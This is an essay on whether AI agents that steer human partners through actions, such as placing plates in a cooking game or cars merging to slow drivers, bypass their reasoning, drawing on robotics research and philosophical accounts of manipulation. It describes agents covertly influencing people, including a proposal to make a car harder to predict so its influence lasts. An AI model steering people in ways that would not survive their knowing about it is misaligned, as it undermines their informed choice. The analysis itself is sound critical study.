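# Does steering a partner through actions rather than words bypass their reasoning?

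## Steering by action and by word

People who share a task influence each other by what they do as well as by what they say. A driver edges into a lane, and the car behind slows down. A cook leaves a knife beside the carrots, and someone else starts chopping. Artificial agents, such as robots and computer-controlled players in games, can also influence people through their actions, and researchers in human-robot interaction now build agents to do this.

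Steering by action means choosing moves, demonstrations or arrangements of the environment to change a partner's behavior, without saying so. Explicit advice means telling the partner in words what to do, with or without a reason. The difference may matter for the partner's reasoning. A partner who thinks over a piece of advice and then follows it has changed course because of a reason. If they instead start chopping because the steerer left a knife out, they may have thought about it too, or the influence may have bypassed their reasoning, so that weighing reasons played no part in what they did.

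### The kitchen example

Take an invented case. A person and an AI agent cook onion soup in a shared kitchen. Somebody has to carry onions to the pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a plate, put the soup on it and take it to the serving counter. The person stands nearer to the serving counter but keeps going for onions, and the team would serve more soups if the person did the plating. The agent could bring this about in several ways:

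- It can stand in front of the onions, so that the person cannot reach them.
- It can demonstrate an efficient division of work, by fetching every onion itself for a few rounds and leaving the plates alone.
- It can put a plate on the counter beside the person.
- It can make the rounds in which the person plates go better than the others, for instance by working faster in them.
- It can say "you plate", and may add a reason.

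Only the last of these is explicit advice.

In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Hong, Levine and Dragan trained agents to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked with people. One agent moved a plate near its partner, who then put down an onion and plated the soup. Another blocked its partner's way to the onions until the partner turned to the tomatoes.

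*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) gives several practical reasons why an agent might not simply speak. Talking can interrupt another conversation, some people have disabilities that make it hard to state their intentions, and a person and a robot may understand the same description differently. For example, someone who asks for oatmeal hasn't said whether to use milk or water, which toppings to prepare or what order to do things in. A robot could ask about each point, but the questions would burden the person.

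Their own robot steers to find out what the person is making. Pancakes and muffins both begin with batter, so watching someone mix batter reveals little about which one they are making. The robot picks actions that lead towards a "critical decision point", where people with different goals would do different things next. It also tries to keep the meal moving. In the soup kitchen, an agent unsure of its partner's plans might create a situation where a soup is ready and an onion is also within reach, then see which one the person reaches for.

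These are good reasons not to make a person explain breakfast step by step, but they are weaker reasons for an agent to avoid saying "you plate", which takes only two words.

### How an agent comes to steer

Nobody has to program the trick with the plate. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, describe the usual method as a combination of two components. One is a model that predicts how the person will react to what the robot does. The other is an optimiser, a procedure that searches for the robot's best course of action. "Best" means highest in reward, the numerical score by which the designers define the robot's task. In slightly simplified notation, the robot picks

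a* = the a that maximises R(s, a, g(s, a))

where s is the starting situation, a is a sequence of robot actions, g(s, a) is the predicted response of the person, and R is the robot's total reward. The robot controls only a. But a also appears inside g, so the search takes account of what each course of action would lead the person to do.

Some invented numbers show how this works in the kitchen. Suppose the team serves six soups in a round when the person plates and four when the person fetches onions. The agent's model predicts a 20% chance that the person will plate if the agent carries on with its own work, so the team can expect 4.4 soups. Putting a plate beside the person raises the chance to 70%, but the time it takes reduces the team's output by 0.3 soups, so the expected total is 5.1. Blocking the onions raises the chance to 90%, but the agent carries nothing while it stands there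 and the team loses a whole soup, so the expected total is 4.8. The agent therefore puts the plate beside the person.

Now suppose the agent can speak, and that saying "you plate" carries no penalty and works 60% of the time. The expected result is 5.2 soups, so the agent speaks. The calculation is the same for a sentence as for a plate. Each is an action with a penalty and a predicted effect, and the person's reason for responding doesn't change the result.

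Designers define the prediction g in different ways. Some assume the person chooses a best response, meaning the action that brings them the most reward given what they expect the robot to do. Others assume the person has a hidden strategy, such as driving aggressively or defensively, that changes in response to the robot's behavior. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, model the person as a learner whose beliefs or preferences change with each observation. Because the robot's actions affect what the person observes, the robot can plan them to influence what the person learns.

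In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) model a partner's adaptation in levels. They start with simple partners that act on the state of the kitchen and do not model anyone else. They then train agents that adapt to those partners, and finally a robot that plays with the adapting agents, which gives it practice with partners that respond to it. The robot and its partner must settle on one of three salads without explicit communication, and the robot models the partner's adaptation to steer the pair towards a shared choice.

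We can't infer how a person thinks from the fact that one of these models predicts their behaviour. A model in which people compute best responses may predict quite well what someone acting from a sensible habit will do, and a learning rule fitted to behaviour may predict the moves of someone who thinks hard before each one.

An agent can also learn to steer without a separate model of the person. Hong and colleagues used offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings which actions lead to reward. Their recordings of people playing together never showed one player passing a plate to get the other to use it. They did show players putting a plate on a counter after picking it up by mistake, and players picking up a nearby plate. The algorithm combined these two behaviours and learned to pass a plate so that the other player would use it. *Learning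 Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) makes the same point about a robot that learns by maximising its reward over repeated interactions with a partner, calling influence "a natural outcome of this optimization procedure".

### What counts as influence in robotics

Sagheb and colleagues also offer a formal definition. It uses the notion of a policy, a rule that maps everything an agent has observed so far to its next action. The robot begins with some policy and the person has a baseline policy of their own. A new robot policy is influential if:

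- it has a higher expected cumulative reward than the robot's initial policy; and
- the person follows a policy different from their baseline when interacting with it.

In their example, an autonomous car merges in front of a speeding driver. The driver changes from aggressive to defensive driving, and the car earns more reward because its task is to keep speeds safe. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, an earlier paper from the same group (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), required only that the actions be part of the robot's optimal policy and cause people nearby to change their behaviour.

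Every option in the kitchen can satisfy the 2025 definition, including the spoken one if the agent's actions include speech. Neither of the definition's conditions concerns how the person's mind changed. The person may have worked out that plating suits their position, reached for the nearest object, or given up on the onions in annoyance. Records of behaviour often don't show which of these happened. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports an Overcooked study in which people playing with an AI partner delivered a larger share of the dishes over time, while the team's performance stayed roughly constant. The delivery counts show that people adapted, but not whether they reasoned their way to the new division of work.

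The definition also leaves open whether the person benefits. In a driving study that appears in both papers, the autonomous car's reward was the negative of the participant's speed, with a penalty for collisions. Participants earned points for progress along the road, so their interests and the car's were directly opposed except in avoiding a crash. Slowing the driver down still counted as influence. The players' goals are more aligned in the soup kitchen, where both want soups served, but a person who likes fetching onions could lose something there too.

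An agent can change what a person does without changing their policy. Suppose a person's rule is to pick up the nearest useful thing. If the agent puts a plate beside them, they plate the soup, but their rule is the same as before. On a strict reading of "policy", the second condition fails, even though the agent achieved its goal. The rule itself changes if the person decides after some rounds that plating is their job. Hong and colleagues treat influence on a person's actions separately from influence on their strategy. They suggest that someone whom the agent keeps blocking from an ingredient may go on avoiding it after the way is clear.

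Sagheb and colleagues distinguish influence by design from influence by action. A robot influences by design through features such as its appearance, posture, gender or transparency, which can make people more or less willing to collaborate. It influences by action through what it does, as when a robot arm hands over an object in a way that affects how the person grasps it. "Design" refers to the design of the robot, not the layout of the room, so an agent that moves a plate is also influencing by action.

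### Can a person answer a plate?

A person can reply to an argument. If the agent says "you plate, because you are nearer the serving counter", the person can say that they are slow with plates, or ask why distance matters more than speed. They may also find that the agent is wrong about who is nearer. If the agent instead rearranges the counter and leaves a plate for them, it states no reason that they could contradict. They can push the plate away, but that doesn't examine the agent's reason, if it had one. They may not even realise that the agent put the plate there for them.

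In one simulation by Tian and colleagues, a simulated person guides a robot arm towards one of three trays without noticing that only one has enough room, which the robot's sensors have detected. The arm's movement is an equal mix of the person's command and the robot's own. The robot uses its half to pull towards the right tray, pulling harder early on, until the person's goal changes. The researchers explicitly assume that the robot "knows best", and they model the person as planning as though the robot were exerting no effort. Telling the person "only that tray has room" would have given them the robot's reason. However, the simulated person changes goals by a fixed mathematical rule, so the result cannot show how a real person would interpret the pull.

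However, people reason about others' actions all the time, even when nothing is said. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner review research in which people, from early in life, work out others' goals, beliefs and knowledge from the features and placement of objects. *Inferring the social meaning of objects with intuitive physics* reports that people can tell what an unfamiliar object is meant to communicate by considering the extra effort it imposes on them, even without a prior convention. A traffic cone is easy to step around, yet people take it as a request to keep out. On this view, a plate at one's elbow can be a message, and an agent standing in front of the onions is a more direct one.

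People may not make all the inferences they are capable of while cooking against the clock. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner themselves say that the detection is only sometimes spontaneous. In the studies by Sagheb and colleagues, drivers yielded to the autonomous car at first, but over repeated encounters they learned to anticipate it and get past. That looks like reasoning, though learning from the score alone might produce much of the same behaviour. The 2022 paper proposed making the car harder to predict so that it would keep its influence for longer. A method that works better when people understand it less is a reason for suspicion, even if those people are thinking hard.

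Steering by words does not always involve an exchange of reasons either. An instruction such as "you plate", with no reason attached, gives the person little to assess beyond the fact that the agent said it, and they may obey without thinking.

### Going around reasoning and doing wrong

Whether an influence bypasses a person's reasoning is a separate question from whether it is wrong. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) similarly separates two questions about manipulation, which philosophers typically distinguish from both rational persuasion and coercion. The "identification question" is which influences are manipulative, and the "evaluation question" is when and why manipulation is immoral. One proposed answer to the identification question is that manipulation bypasses reason, but philosophers disagree about what bypassing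 would involve.

The kitchen example shows that whether an influence bypasses a person's reasoning doesn't settle whether it is wrong. Suppose the person has said they would like to plate, and the agent slides over a plate, which they pick up without thinking. Their reasoning at that moment played no part, but it is hard to see who would object. Now suppose the agent threatens to ruin every soup unless the person plates, and the person weighs the threat and gives in. This influence is wrong even though it worked through their reasoning. A lie about rotten onions would also work through their reasoning, but from a false premise.

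Some writers define manipulation without mentioning reasoning. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to individual users, identifies manipulation by whose interests it serves and says that it is not inherently unethical. That kind of test depends on what the plate does for the person, so it could clear the agent even if the person never noticed the plate's effect on them. In a book-length theory of manipulation, Cohen (2025) also argues that it is often but not inherently morally bad.

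The questions affect each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who counts every influence other than persuasion and coercion as manipulation, and holds that manipulation is always wrong, must conclude that only rational persuasion is legitimate. That view would condemn a helpful demonstration in the kitchen without considering how the person understood it.

A common defence of steering is that influence is unavoidable, since the plate will make some choices easier than others wherever it stands. The same encyclopedia entry gives a counterexample, in which a man is on a subway train so packed that passengers cannot help bumping into one another. He uses the crush to shove a rival for a job off the train just as the door closes. The shove is not excused by the fact that some bumping was unavoidable. By the same argument, the agent is still responsible for choosing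 where to put the plate because of its effect on the person.

An agent's responsibility for steering its partner depends partly on whether its aim was good. Hong and colleagues call influence a "double-edged sword" because an agent that knows more than its partner can act as a coach, while an agent with the wrong objective, or a wrong picture of the situation, can make the partner perform worse. If the agent misjudges which player is quicker with the plates and says "you plate, you're quicker," the partner hears the mistaken reason and can correct it.

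## What it means to bypass someone's reasoning

Whether a plate on the counter bypassed someone's reasoning depends on what reasoning includes. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, lists what he calls the rational capacities, which let people check and revise their beliefs by the basic rules of logic, judge their options by their own beliefs and values, adjust those beliefs and values in light of new information, and act on their conclusions. In the soup kitchen, a person uses these capacities when they see that the soup is done, notice that nobody is near the plates, drop their plan to fetch another onion, and go to the pot.

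Philosophers have mostly discussed bypassing while trying to define manipulation, and they use "bypassing" to mean very different things. Some reserve it for influence that doesn't engage reasoning at all, so very few of the actions that steer a partner would count. Others apply it to almost any influence that isn't an argument, which would include nearly all such actions.

### No deliberation at all

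In the strictest sense, an influence bypasses reasoning when it produces behaviour without any input from the person's deliberation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine it, where a hidden message urges viewers to drink Coke and they do so without thinking about it. The entry adds that this picture is probably inaccurate, and that people also wildly exaggerate the power of hypnosis and conditioning.

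Gorin's examples are even further from ordinary life. In one, taken from Harry Frankfurt, a man called Black can determine what another man chooses by controlling what happens in his brain. In another, from Alfred Mele, a dean who wants a professor to work harder hires psychologists to brainwash her. They give her the motives of a productive scholar and remove the values that held her back.

Very little of what people call manipulation bypasses reasoning in this way. The encyclopedia entry begins with ten tactics a man might use on a woman who won't do what he wants, such as making her feel guilty, nagging her, exaggerating the advantages of his plan or threatening to withdraw his friendship. She still deliberates in every case. She may give in because she is tired of the nagging, but wanting it to stop is a reason, and she has weighed it.

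So the strict reading fails as a definition of manipulation, though it is still a clear account of what bypassing could be. The plate example would fit the strict reading if the person reached for the nearest object as automatically as they reach for the light switch at home. Even then, the habit might have begun with reasoning, for example if the person decided last week to pick up any plate within reach.

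### Influence the person doesn't notice

A looser reading requires only that the influence escape the person's conscious attention. The political theorist Alan Ware proposed an early version in 1981. As Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* summarises Ware's definition, you manipulate someone when you structure their environment to change their choice, and succeed, without their knowing or understanding what you are doing. The example of the agent with the plate closely fits this definition.

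Alan Strudler (2005), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a chain of events that changes someone's behaviour "only because the person is unaware of that chain". Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which people aren't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of.

This reading works well for framing effects, in which the wording of a fact changes what people decide. In one of Gorin's cases, a ninety-year-old patient insists on a treatment that her doctor considers futile. He doesn't intend to provide it but doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. Ninety per cent of patients survive the treatment, and he tells her, truthfully, that ten per cent do not. She decides it is too risky and "refuses" it. She thinks about what he says but doesn't realise how much the wording affects her decision.

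Guilt trips are the standard counterexample. Barnhill imagines a father who thinks his daughter should save her money instead of going to Brazil. All weekend he tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, and she cancels. She may know what he is doing and feel guilty anyway. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, repeats a nastier case from Gorin, in which a recovering alcoholic and a colleague are competing for a promotion. The colleague drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, without hiding that he wants her to relapse. She relapses and loses the promotion.

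Klenk also objects to the consequences of defining manipulation as hidden influence. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride to sell a more expensive model, and the buyer notices. By this definition, the salesman wasn't manipulating, although he behaved just as he would have with a more gullible buyer. Klenk thinks this wrongly makes manipulation depend on the buyer rather than the salesman. The definition also suggests that people who fail to notice manipulation are partly at fault, and that the remedy is to train the public to notice it rather than to restrain the manipulators.

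These are serious objections to a definition of manipulation, but they are weaker when the question is whether an influence bypassed someone's reasoning, because that depends on what happened in the person's mind. The buyer can consider the flattery only if they notice it.

Some philosophers require only that the influencer's intention be hidden, since someone who knows that another person is trying to influence them, but is wrong about the purpose, may not think to resist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a teenager nagging for a new phone, whose intention is obvious. The distinction between a hidden action and a hidden intention is still useful for steering by action, because much of it happens in plain view. A person can watch the agent put down the plate without knowing why it did so, or how likely they themselves are to pick up whatever is nearest.

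### Influence that is not a reason

On a still looser reading, an influence bypasses reasoning even when the person notices it and deliberates, as long as something other than a reason affects the result. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options unchanged but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". In Barnhill's example, the owner of a house bakes cookies before showing it to buyers, knowing that the smell will make them keener. Even if the buyers spend an hour discussing the roof and the price, the smell will still affect their decision.

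But using the smell of cookies to influence people isn't always manipulative. In Barnhill's companion case, a bakery puts cookies by an open window to attract people walking past. That seems fine because the smell, though a poor motive for buying a house, is an acceptable motive for buying a cookie.

Other harmless influences also work without giving reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking, which needn't be manipulative even when they tell smokers nothing new. It also mentions dressing up for an interview, which is weak evidence of what someone is usually like. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, adds what he calls "non-rational counselling", in which a psychologist uses conditioning to give a patient desires that fit what the patient already believes there is reason to do.

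We could try to defend this reading by counting emotions as part of reason, so that a frightening picture of a diseased lung gives a smoker a reason to stop. But then we would have to decide which appeals to emotion are acceptable, which, according to the encyclopedia entry, is close to the question we started with. The same difficulty arises in the kitchen, because if every influence that isn't an argument bypasses reasoning, then both a plate put out to steer someone and good lighting over the chopping board bypass it.

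### Influence that uses reasoning and damages it

On all these readings, the manipulator's influence works somewhere outside good reasoning. Gorin describes a presidential candidate, Jones, who quotes Scripture to win over religious conservatives although he doubts that God exists. His listeners infer that he is like them, which they consider a reason to vote for him. His plan works only if they can draw that inference.

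Cases like this have led several philosophers to say that manipulation engages reasoning and makes it go worse. Jason Hanna (2015) suggests that at least some manipulation uses nonrational means that affect deliberation "for the worse". Massimo Renzo's *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025) goes further. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his account, a manipulator deliberately interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so the person either fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. The person can still respond to reasons, and the manipulator exploits that ability for their own ends.

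Renzo applies this even to manipulation for someone's own good. If I trick you into achieving one of your own goals, I still haven't left you free to choose whether and how to pursue it. An agent that steers someone towards the job they prefer would not be exempt from his criticism just because it means well.

The encyclopedia entry raises the question of which reasons matter in these accounts. A person who enjoys fetching onions has a reason to keep fetching them, and the team's score gives them a reason to stop. If the plate makes them more responsive to the score and less to what they enjoy, we can't say whether it damaged their reasoning until we decide how much each reason should count.

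Trickery accounts are more specific about what goes wrong. Noggle compares a manipulator to someone adjusting a person's "psychological levers", which are their beliefs, desires and emotions. Ideally, people's beliefs are true and they attend to the relevant ones, their desires match what they think they have most reason to do, and their emotions suit the situation. On Noggle's account, someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person away from these ideals, as the manipulator understands them. They can do this with a true statement that draws attention to something irrelevant.

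On Noggle's account, whether an act is manipulation depends on the agent's intention, so the same method can be manipulation in one case and counselling in another. An agent that draws a person's attention to a plate because it judges that plates are what matters now isn't manipulating them. It would be manipulating them if it used the plate to distract them from a pot it knew was about to burn.

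Claudia Mills (1995) defines manipulation more narrowly, as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. Barnhill objects that this leaves out the cookies in the house, since nobody presents the smell as a reason to buy. She mostly accepts Noggle's account but thinks it covers too much. In one of her fictional cases, an adviser tells a president that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected, and the president acts more selfishly than he should. The adviser has moved him away from an ideal, but Barnhill considers this ordinary, if unprincipled, advice. She therefore adds that manipulation makes people fall short of ideals in ways that typically aren't in their own interest, or are unlikely to be in their interest in the case at hand.

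### Gorin's argument

Jones's religious voters are only the beginning of Gorin's case against what he calls the Bypass or Subvert View. According to this view, manipulation necessarily either bypasses or subverts the rational capacities of the person it influences. He considers one interpretation after another and looks for a case of manipulation that it leaves out:

1. Suppose manipulation must bypass the rational capacities entirely. Jones manipulates his voters, but his plan depends on their making an inference.
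2. Suppose it must actively interfere with the capacities, by causing a state of mind in which they can't work properly. Officials do this when they frighten the public before pushing through a security law. The doctor who mentions deaths instead of survivors causes no such state. He exploits a bias that his patient already had.
3. Suppose it must stop the capacities from doing their job, and their job is to help people achieve their own ends. This covers the doctor, because his patient wants any treatment that might lengthen her life. It leaves out a man who believes in God and thinks that life would be meaningless without one. His cousin, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the best arguments for atheism in the hope that he will kill himself, and after reflection he does. Given his beliefs and values, nothing hindered his reasoning.
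4. Suppose instead that the job of the capacities is to guide people to what they really have reason to do, whatever they currently believe. Now the cousin does subvert them, since he exploits a mistaken belief about what would justify suicide. But a manipulator who cares only whether a reason works will use a good reason when it works better than a bad one.

Gorin gives two examples of manipulating people by giving them good reasons. In the first, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. To win your trust, they spend those months giving you sensible advice, sound arguments and true information. Then they have to leave the country and never tell the lie. In the second, a candidate called Green cares only about global warming. She finds out which other policies are popular, argues well for them and wins, then puts most of her effort into environmental measures that her voters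 oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were also the right ones.

The Green case is a less convincing counterexample to the older view than the planned lie. Green's voters didn't know what she mainly intended to do in office, which was surely relevant to their decision, so a defender could say that she did impede their reasoning. This is harder to say about the planned lie, because every piece of advice was good and the one reason to be suspicious disappeared when the liar left the country. A defender would have to deny that the liar was manipulating anyone during those two months. Gorin expects most people to disagree, because someone who later read the plan in the liar's diary could reasonably complain of having been manipulated.

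If he is right, an influence can fully engage someone's reasoning and still be manipulative. An agent that shows its partner a truly efficient way to divide the work is giving them good evidence, but that doesn't settle whether it is manipulating them. Using words instead of actions wouldn't settle it either, since the liar and both candidates used only words.

### Pressure

Guilt trips and nagging needn't hide anything or create false beliefs, so another group of accounts treats them as pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms with him. Refusing would be awkward, though not overwhelmingly difficult. Faden, Beauchamp and King place such cases between rational persuasion and coercion.

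Michael Kligman and Charles Culver (1992) draw the line between manipulation and coercion at incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most writers who link manipulation to pressure claim only that some manipulation is pressure, so framing effects don't count against their view.

A person under pressure can still reason well. The doctor's displeasure is a real disadvantage of refusing, and a patient who takes it into account has made no obvious mistake. Pressure makes refusing less attractive, and someone can apply it without hiding anything.

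### Changing the person or changing the situation

The accounts above mostly concern someone's mind, but steering by action often changes their surroundings. Noggle sets aside cases in which the influencer alters only the victim's circumstances. He compares altering circumstances to herding cattle, and influencing the mind to riding a horse.

A case of Joel Rudinow's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, contains both kinds of influence. A man who wants to stay in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer. The officer believes him and takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist there isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules require her to admit anyone the police bring in for admission. The man has changed what the officer believes and left the psychiatrist with no other permitted option.

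However, changing someone's situation can also be a way of changing the person. In *Othello*, Iago drops a handkerchief where it will make Othello jealous, which affects Othello's mind as directly as any speech. Barnhill therefore distinguishes manipulating a situation from manipulating a person by the response the influencer wants. Someone who changes a situation so that the response they want becomes the ideal one has manipulated the situation, while someone who changes it to produce a less than ideal response has manipulated the person.

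When an agent moves a plate next to someone, it saves them a walk, which gives them a slightly better reason to plate. The plate is also a bright object next to their hand, so they may reach for it without considering whether plating is a good idea. Knowing that the agent moved the plate doesn't tell us which of these made the difference.

### Careless influence

Klenk tries to bring all these cases under one definition. He defines manipulative action as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard to whether it reveals to them any reasons they may have. The guilt-tripping father doesn't care whether his daughter understands why she should save her money, and Jones doesn't care whether quoting Scripture gives voters a good reason to choose him.

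Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, says that a method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what their reasons support because they recognise those reasons. This doesn't require an argument, since a picture or a display of emotion can do it. He counts a school cafeteria manager who promotes healthy food by where it is placed as a manipulator, though he doesn't think manipulation is always wrong. He suggests that parents often manipulate small children and may be right to do so.

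He also suggests checking for carelessness by asking whether the influencer would have picked a different method if this one had revealed no reasons. In the earlier invented example, the reward-maximising agent in the soup kitchen spoke only because it expected slightly more soup from speaking than from moving the plate. If "you plate" had worked half the time instead of 60%, it would have moved the plate. Its calculation leaves out why the person responds, so by Klenk's standard the agent is as careless when it talks as when it moves the plate. Adding "because you are nearer" wouldn't help if the agent added the words only to raise the success rate.

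Some people will doubt that such an agent has aims in the sense that manipulation requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses to the same problem with online algorithms, including saying that machines manipulate only in a looser sense and blaming designers who didn't take enough care. An agent whose reward included a term for helping its partner understand the task might also avoid the charge of manipulation.

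Carelessness is a fact about the influencer. Klenk himself says that his definition of manipulative action isn't an account of what it is to be manipulated. A careless agent could pick a method that happens to make its partner think hard, and a careful one could fail to engage its partner's reasoning at all.

### Three tests

No reading of bypassing covers everything that people call manipulation, and several count harmless things as well. The disagreements do suggest three questions about the person on the receiving end, which anyone can ask about a particular case without first settling on a definition:

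- The reasons test: does the person's response change when the reasons change?
- The disclosure test: would the influence survive the person's knowing what the influencer is doing and why?
- The control test: could the person easily do otherwise?

The reasons test comes from an idea found in both Gorin's list of capacities and Renzo's theory, that a reasoning person adjusts to what there is reason to do. To apply it, we keep the influence the same, vary the facts that bear on the choice, and see whether the response changes. A response can pass in part. The doctor's patient passes to the extent that she would presumably care whether ten or sixty per cent of patients died. But her answer also depends on whether the doctor says how many died or how many survived, which gives her no new reason. Jones's voters pass more clearly, if we suppose that they would abandon him for backing a policy they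 hated. So passing the test doesn't show that an influence is innocent.

The disclosure test restates Strudler's definition as a question. It catches the person preparing the enormous lie and Jones, whose voters would presumably feel differently if they knew what he believed. It misses the guilt trip, because the daughter can know what her father is doing and why, and still cancel her holiday. Strudler claimed only that his condition was sufficient for manipulation, so the guilt trip doesn't refute him.

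The control test comes from the pressure accounts, and the philosopher Yashar Saghai has proposed a similar condition for nudges. The test distinguishes the patient who would merely find it awkward to refuse a drug from one who faces a serious threat. "Easily" has to cover difficulties inside the person as well as outside. Nothing external prevents the recovering alcoholic from turning down a drink, but it isn't easy for her, and her rival is counting on that. Framing passes the control test, since the doctor's patient could have kept insisting.

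### Testing the plate

Suppose the agent puts a plate beside a player who picks up whatever is nearest. The player takes the plate whether the soup is ready or the pot is empty, so they fail the reasons test. Someone then tells them that the agent leaves plates there because they grab whatever is close, and because the team serves more soup when they plate. They keep grabbing plates, so the influence survives disclosure. They also pass the control test, because they could put the plate down at any moment and lose no more than a second.

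The disclosure result needs careful interpretation, because telling the player why the agent moved the plate also gives them a reason to plate. If they keep plating, they might be doing so for that reason rather than because of the original influence. One way to check is to empty the pot again. If they then leave the plate alone, the explanation probably worked as advice.

A different player takes the plate as a message that their partner has seen an order coming in. They check that the soup is nearly done and pick up the plate. They would have left it if the pot had been empty, so they pass the reasons test. But the agent has no information about orders. It put the plate there because its model predicted that this would probably get the player to do the plating. If the player found that out, they would go back to their onions, so they fail the disclosure test, even though they reasoned sensibly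 from what they knew and could easily have ignored the plate.

An action can also raise a problem only under the control test. Suppose the plate takes up the last free space on the counter, so the player can't put down an onion without clearing something first. This player knows what the agent is doing and why, and would refuse to plate if no soup were cooking. But clearing the counter takes several seconds in a timed game, and they might have preferred to go on with the onions if the agent had left them room.

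When the soup is ready, all three players pick up the plate and serve. To tell them apart, an observer would have to empty the pot, explain the plate or make room on the counter, and then see what each player did.

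## Moves that change what the partner gains

A crowded counter gives a player holding an onion a reason to plate instead, since clearing a space would take several seconds. Roboticists often build steering on the same principle. The agent raises the reward for one of its partner's options or lowers it for another, and the partner switches to whichever option is now best. This may still bypass the partner's reasoning, even though it works by giving them a reason.

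In a small game, a person and an agent each choose A or B. If both choose A, the person gets 3 points and the agent gets 2. If both choose B, the person gets 2 and the agent 3. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. In the kitchen, A could be the division of work where the person fetches onions, and B the one where the person plates.

### Leaders and followers

Suppose the agent moves first in each round, and the person sees its move before choosing. If the agent chooses A, the person does best to choose A too, and the agent gets 2 points. If the agent chooses B, the person does best to choose B, since 2 points are better than none, and the agent gets 3. So the agent chooses B. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds. The leader works out the follower's best response to each possible move, then picks the move that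 leaves the leader best off after that response.

The formula from the kitchen example still applies, with g(s, a) as the person's predicted response to the agent's action a. A leader-follower planner calculates that response with a second maximisation:

g(s, a) = the h that maximises R_H(s, a, h)

Here h is what the person does and R_H is the person's own reward. The agent has to solve the person's problem to solve its own.

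Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) applied this to driving in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. Autonomous cars had traditionally predicted where other drivers would go and planned to stay out of their way. A car that also predicts how a driver will react to it can use its own speed to change the driver's. In an invented example, a driver likes to travel at 30 metres per second but dislikes going at a different speed from the robot car in front. If h is the driver's speed and r is the robot's, the driver's reward is −(h − 30)² − (h − r)². The driver's best speed is halfway between 30 and r, so whenever the robot slows by one metre per second, the driver slows by half a metre per second.

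The robot's reward is now −h − 0.05(30 − r)², which falls as the driver speeds up or as the robot slows below 30. A robot that treats the driver's speed as fixed gains nothing by slowing down. A robot that accounts for the driver's response slows to 25, and the driver slows to 27.5.

Sadigh's *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017) explains that the real planner does this with whole paths instead of single speeds. For each small change in the car's path, it adds the direct effect on the car's reward to the effect that comes through the driver's response, and it replans at every step. It gets the driver's reward by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain recordings of someone driving. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) describes this reward as a weighted sum of features of the situation,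 with weights that differ between drivers and are chosen to make the recorded driving as probable as possible.

The thesis begins with a game in which the driver and the car each try to influence the other. Sadigh simplifies it because the full version is too hard to compute, and because people tend not to play the equilibria of such games in everyday tasks. In the simplified version, the driver responds to the car but never tries to change what the car does.

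### Ten drivers in a simulator

Ten people, all with at least two years' driving experience, tried the planner in a simple two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the car was rewarded only for its own speed and for avoiding collisions. In the experimental condition, the researchers also rewarded it for getting the driver to do something, such as slow down, move to one side or go first at an intersection. They did not specify how the car should do this. It slowed drivers by merging in front of them, moved them sideways by occupying two lanes, and got them to go first by backing up slightly.

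Sadigh reports that all three worked. The square of the drivers' speed was significantly lower when the car tried to slow them (F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001). Drivers also shifted towards the intended side, and significantly more of them went first at the intersection. Their behaviour changed in the intended direction but did not match that of a simulated driver who fitted the model perfectly.

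The three manoeuvres change the driver's situation in different ways. Backing up at an intersection gives the driver room, while merging in front takes away space they were about to use. Either way, the driver has a good reason for what they do next. If the driver learned that the car merged purely to slow them down, they might be annoyed, but they would still have to brake because the car would be in front of them.

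A driver may also brake by reflex, before thinking. Even then, the braking depends on the reasons to brake, since drivers don't normally slam on the brakes when the road ahead is clear.

### Moves that reveal what someone wants

A leader can predict the follower's best response only if it knows roughly what the follower wants. Some drivers never brake for a merging car, and a driver who is attentive now may later be looking at a phone. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) therefore let the car test the driver, for example by inching forward at an intersection and observing how the driver responds.

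The car keeps a probability for each type of driver and updates it by how likely that type would have been to react as the driver did. Its reward includes a bonus for reducing its uncertainty about the driver, and it balances that bonus against its ordinary task. Sadigh and colleagues found that this method estimated a driver's style or attention significantly better than passive observation.

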